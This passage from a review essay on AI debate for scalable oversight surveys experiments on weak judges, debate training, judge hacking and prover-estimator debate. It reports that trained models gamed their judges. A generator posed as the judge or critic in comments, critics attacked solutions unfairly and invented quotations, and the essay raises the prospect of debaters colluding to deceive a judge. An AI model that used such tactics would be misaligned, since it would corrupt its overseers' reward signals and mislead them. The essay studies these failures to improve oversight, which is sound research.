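Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, changed both the debate and the baseline. One model, the proposer, solves a problem and defends its solution. A second copy of the model acts as critic and may agree or disagree, so neither has to argue against its own assessment. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is right. The baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution to the judge without a critic. The problems came from programming competitions and from ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles, and the judge could see them in full.

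The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which prevents a judge from doing well by giving the same verdict every time. For right solutions, precision is the share of the judge's "correct" verdicts that are justified, and recall is the share of right solutions that the judge accepts. The two combine into

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The same calculation for wrong solutions gives a second F1, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 70 of 100 solutions are right, a judge that accepts everything is 70% accurate. Its F1 is 82% for right solutions and 0% for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 41%.

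| Task | Debaters | Judge | Gain over consultancy (points of macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0, or +7.3 with a simpler prompt |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings, by 7 to 16 points. In those three, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 points, and judges did not reject noticeably more correct ones. For training, it is more valuable to reduce wrong acceptances than wrong rejections, because accepting a wrong answer rewards the model for it.

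In the two failures, the critic and the judge were about equally good at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the successful pairings, the critic was better at this than the judge was without a critic. The judges in these pairings also checked the critic's claims themselves, for example by working through a proposed counterexample. In a review of correct verdicts, they had done their own checking in at least 91% of the cases with a critic. For gpt-oss-20B, the rate was 67–82% without a critic and 16–31% with one. It tended to summarize the critic's objection and rely on it instead of testing it.

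Rebuttals did not measurably help judges. Those who saw only the solution and the critic's opening position did as well as those who read the full debate, and in the successful pairings the two formats led to the same verdict 94–99% of the time. The successful method was therefore close to the single critiques that Saunders's and McAleese's teams gave to human raters, and it did not need the long exchange that Irving's argument relies on. A full exchange might still matter in training, which Elasky's team did not test.

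The explanation is a plausible hypothesis, but it rests on only five pairings. Both conditions held or failed together, so the data cannot show whether one would be enough, and the successful pairings also involved the most capable models. Elasky and colleagues recommend checking in advance whether the critic beats the judge, but this requires an answer key, which fuzzy tasks do not have.

The successful judges also ended up within three points of the critic's score but did not surpass it, so a developer who trusted the critic could have used its verdicts directly. A separate judge is useful when the critic might be dishonest, but nobody had trained these critics to win.

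### Judges who already have an opinion

Michael's judges knew nothing about the stories, so they had no prior beliefs to give up, but real overseers often have them, as Irving's team had feared. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people with mainstream or skeptical views judge COVID-19 claims without access to the sources, and found that debate helped them more than consultancy did.

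Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people in total. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. Each participant chose the statement they thought was true, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

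Accuracy rose significantly with debate, from 41.3% to 57.6%, but did not change significantly with consultancy, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started below chance, so guessing at random the second time would have raised its accuracy to about 50%. Debate led consultancy by 19 points when measured by change in accuracy, but by only 9 points when measured by final accuracy. In a further experiment, participants read a debate on one subtopic and then answered a question about a related one. They scored 58.4%, not significantly above chance.

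Combining participants' choices into group votes weighted by confidence helped more than debate alone. The accuracy of these votes rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

Results with model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%. The rise was barely significant (p = 0.044) and the fall narrowly missed significance (p = 0.068), so neither is strong evidence about these particular models. Three other proprietary models showed no significant change. Accuracy fell for all three small open models, including a drop from 72.3% to 47.5% for Gemma 3 4B. Claude Sonnet 4 also got worse with consultancy.

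### How far the two 2026 papers conflict

Elasky's title says that debate helps weak judges and Carro's says that weaker models do not benefit, but their experiments conflict less than the titles do because they made different comparisons. Elasky's team compared a judge who hears a critic with a judge who hears only the proposer. Carro's team mainly compared a judge's answers before and after a debate. A judge could do better with a critic than after hearing only one side and still do no better than it did alone, as happened on several of Kenton's tasks.

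The tasks differ in what a judge can check. A judge can work through a program on a suggested input and see it fail. A judge can't test a claim about American aviation policy in the 1970s this way, and must either remember the facts or decide whom to believe. Carro's debaters also had to defend assigned statements, so in every debate a capable model argued for something false, whereas Elasky's critics could agree when the solution was right.

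Most of Carro's proprietary judge models were right about 85% of the time or more before the debate, so they had little to learn from it. Elasky's condition implies small gains for such judges, and Carro and colleagues interpret their result for Claude Sonnet 4 as evidence that the same limit applies to factual claims. Their human participants knew much less and had more to gain. But a large knowledge gap is not enough, since the small open models knew less than the proprietary ones and became less accurate after debate. Kenton's results also suggest that debate is most useful to judges who are weaker than the debaters but can still follow them.

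The remaining disagreement is about human judges. Carro's participants improved without being able to check anything, which Elasky's account, based only on model judges, does not explain. Elasky's team did not test a critic with human judges, and Carro's did not use problems that a judge could work through. It is therefore still unknown whether people reviewing code would test a critic's objections, as the stronger models did, or just repeat them, as gpt-oss-20B tended to.

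## Training models through debate

Irving's team proposed training models through debate by rewarding them for winning. This is a harder test than a debate between existing models, because a model in training learns whatever wins. If a judge tends to believe long or emphatic criticism, an untrained critic may never exploit this tendency, but a critic rewarded for each success over thousands of attempts probably will. This form of reward hacking, which exploits a judge's errors, is called judge hacking, and either side of a debate can do it.

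After training models through debate, a developer can discard the debate and keep only the model that proposes answers. Whether those answers have improved therefore matters more than whether the judge chose correctly.

### The first training runs

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported the first training result in which judge accuracy rose. They trained debaters on two-option questions from QuALITY and assigned each debater an answer, which was wrong half the time. The rise in accuracy shows that training debaters to win can help a judge. But because the debaters did not choose their answers, the experiment could not show whether debate teaches a model to give better ones.

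Wells and colleagues (2026) let the model choose which answer to defend. A proposer solved a competition mathematics problem, a critic attacked the solution, and a judge accepted or rejected it. The proposer and critic were copies of Qwen3-30B, and the judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Proposers trained through debate became more accurate than those trained through open consultancy, but less accurate than those trained on the true answers. When Qwen3-30B was the judge, the three methods gave similar results, because it could tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly from the start.

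The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, whether or not it had found a mistake. In longer debates, where the critic had the last word, it would call a solution correct and then attack it once the proposer could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

The proposers kept improving anyway. This may be because the training method scores each solution against other solutions to the same problem. If the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of incorrect ones, the correct solutions still score higher on average than the incorrect ones, even though most of them lose. This would stop working if the critic won every time. The result comes from a single random seed, and the team put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for consultancy.

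A cheaper experiment suggests that much of the benefit may come from having any critic at all. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem and favoring those the judge scored highest. On programming problems, favoring high-scoring solutions more strongly raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Giving the judge a critique to read removed this over-fitting. Favoring the most damaging critiques, instead of using unselected ones, did not significantly improve the results further.

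The group calls that last result inconclusive because the experiment used few problems and the estimates became noisier as selection became stronger. Choosing among solutions a model already writes also cannot reveal tactics the model would discover only through training.

### Google DeepMind's experiment

The largest test so far came in August 2026 from Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which replaces the human raters of RLHF with a model. The team, several of whom had worked on Google DeepMind's 2024 debate study, trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems in this way:

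1. The generator, a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, writes a solution.
2. The critic, which is the same model with a different prompt, reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. A weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and decides whether the final answer is right. It does this eight times.
4. The generator's reward is *r*, the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's is 1 − *r*. If six of the eight votes go to the generator, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

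Training updated the generator and critic together but not the judge. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems, which were held out from training. The generator started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers used the true answers only to measure progress, except in one comparison run that trained on them directly.

In the baseline, the judge read the solution without a critique. The generator's reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then fell. To follow the judge's performance, the team used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

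MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong answers the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. Like the macro-F1 that Elasky's team used, this metric is low for a judge that approves nearly everything, even when most answers are right.

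The baseline judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) fell steadily. The generator had learned to insert comments in which it posed as the judge or the critic. Such comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written reasoning shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With debate, the judge's MCC took much longer to decline, and accuracy leveled off instead of collapsing. The table shows peak accuracy on the validation problems.

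| Source of reward | Peak accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.63 |
| Judge with debate | 74.74 |
| True answers | 77.30 |

Taking the baseline as the bottom of the scale and training on true answers as the top, the performance gap recovered is

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

The absolute gain is only about 2 points. The percentage is also sensitive to the top figure, which comes from a single run. Debate would have recovered 37% of the gap if that figure were one point higher, and 57% if it were one point lower.

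Kenton and colleagues put more weight on the stability. On a fuzzy task, a developer has no true answers and so cannot see when accuracy peaks. Such a developer would reach the baseline's 72.63% only by happening to stop training at the right moment. Debate took longer to peak, but its accuracy fell much less if training continued past that point.

Two simpler remedies failed. Showing the judge two solutions and asking which was better sped up the hacking. Making the generator write in short numbered steps, so the judge could check them one at a time, lowered peak accuracy and led to a faster decline.

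### What the critic learned

These gains depended on capping the length of the critiques, at 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs. In preliminary runs without a cap, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased toward long arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that the generator's accuracy then collapsed, in a post that shares the paper's title, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The paper concludes that in debate training the players will by default learn to hack the judge, unless developers restrict them.

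Even the capped critic was far from an ideal reviewer. One version of its prompt told it to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely did by the end, when it behaved the same as a critic prompted to make the strongest case against the solution. It pointed out steps that the generator had skipped, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems and declared flaws in bold type and capitals.

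Brown-Cohen and Kenton mostly do not mind this, since they keep only the generator's first answer and discard the critic's work. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defense attorney, who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. They worry that a word limit strict enough to prevent hacking may also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error. This problem may be less visible in mathematics, because 150 words is often enough to point out a bad step in a competition solution. The same limit would be much tighter for explaining what is wrong with a research plan.

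A further experiment trained only the critic, using the true answers. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. Elasky's team had found that a critic helps when it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. This result suggests that such an advantage may not be enough if the judge responds too little or too inconsistently to the critic's arguments.

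Rebuttals, which had added nothing measurable in Elasky's experiment, helped when the judge was weak enough. The researchers turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. The judge was then easy to hack in the baseline, harder to hack with a critic, and hardest when the generator could answer the critic. With rebuttals, the final accuracy nearly matched that of the normal judge with only a critic. But the players behaved worse, with the critic inventing quotations from the solution and the generator replying with accusations in capital letters.

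In preliminary runs, Kenton's team also tried critics that did not learn. These critics did no better than the baseline, and the team concluded that the critic must train alongside the generator. This conflicts with Arcadia's finding that an unoptimized critic did about as well as an optimized one. The results may differ because a generator in real training has time to discover what a fixed critic misses, but has little chance to do so when the solutions are picked from 50 existing ones. Neither experiment is strong enough to establish whether the critic must train.

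The main limitation is that every problem had one correct final answer. Nobody has shown that debate training brings the same stability to fuzzy tasks, where a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from one that only seems sound. Scoring only the final answer also makes the judge's job harder in one respect. A solution with a faulty step can still end in the right number, so a judge who accepts the critic's point may have to work out the answer alone.

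### Flaws that neither side can find

In Irving's prime-counting debate, Bob always knew which half of the range contained the error. But sometimes a debater knows that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Fast tests can show Bob that the number has factors without showing him what they are. Alice splits her claim into two, that there is no factor in the lower half of the possible range and that there is none in the upper half. One of these is false, but Bob has to guess which. Narrowing the range to a single number takes about a thousand rounds, and if Bob guesses wrong in any of them, he is left disputing a true claim.

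This is an obfuscated argument, a false argument whose flaw neither side can locate. Alice does not need to know the factors either. Letting Bob win by insisting that there is a mistake somewhere would not solve the problem, because he could say the same about any long, correct argument. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) traces the problem to a 2020 report by Beth Barnes and describes a proposed answer, prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published in 2025.

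In the new game, Alice is the prover and Bob the estimator. Alice splits her claim into parts, and Bob gives each part a probability of being true. Alice then picks the part where she thinks his estimate is most wrong, and they repeat the process on that part until they reach a claim simple enough to check. She is rewarded for showing that his estimates are wrong.

With the 600-digit number, Bob can now give each half of the range a probability of 50%, which honestly reflects what he knows. Alice does not know where the factor is, so she cannot tell which estimate is too low and gains nothing on average by guessing. If her claim were true and she could prove every part of it, she could expose any estimate that was too low.

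The guarantee holds only if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probability estimates for its parts do not overturn the conclusion. A correct argument with many steps can fail this condition. If 1,000 independent steps must all hold and the estimator gives each a probability of 99.9%, no single estimate is noticeably wrong, but together they imply only a 37% chance that the whole argument holds. The prover must also be able to break the claim down into parts that the final checker can verify, and the estimator must play its best response to the prover's strategy.

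Guan and Hou tested whether models could learn to debate this way. They used questions from QuALITY and small Llama models with 1, 3 or 8 billion parameters. Larger models checked the final claims. Training rewarded the prover for exposing bad estimates and penalized the estimator by the Brier score, (*y* − *p*)², where *p* is its estimate and *y* is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. An estimator that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

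The assumptions did not hold in practice. The estimator's scores fluctuated without steadily improving. In a sample debate, its estimates stayed near 50% even though it could read the story. The prover's claims drifted away from the claims they were supposed to support, and its average reward stayed negative or close to zero.

Guan and Hou conclude that the incentives in the theory do not translate into something models can learn by ordinary training, and that the problem is structural rather than a matter of scale. Their evidence does not support the claim that the problem is structural. The 1-billion-parameter prover barely changed from its starting behavior, so the experiment cannot show what a prover that had learned the game would do. The debates were also shallow, and none included an obfuscated argument, so the protocol's defense against obfuscation remains untested. The result does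 suggest that it may be hard to train models to play the game.

### Much stronger models

All of these games assume that the two sides really compete. Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that two models that are already misaligned could cooperate to fool the judge. The two researchers plan to start debate training before models become misaligned, and to train them in a way that discourages collusion from the start.

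The size of the capability gap between judge and debaters also matters. In the DeepMind experiment, both were Gemini models with similar training. A person overseeing a far more capable system might be fooled in ways that did not come up there. Kenton and colleagues reply that developers may never face such a large gap, since each generation of models could judge the next. But each generation would then depend on the judgment of the one before, as in recursive reward modeling.

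Irving, now chief scientist at the organization Resolution, debated the prospects with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, at a conference in August 2026. The LessWrong user gustaf (2026) published the discussion as *Transcript*. Yudkowsky expected superalignment, the alignment of AI systems far more capable than people, to be "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors". If he is right, a sound protocol would not be enough, because the organizations using it would also have to get everything else right.

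Irving signaled strong disagreement, but he does not think there is time to spare. 80,000 Hours, which produces a podcast on global problems, asked him when the right time to slow down would be. He answered "Now" and added that a careful analysis would put it some way in the past.
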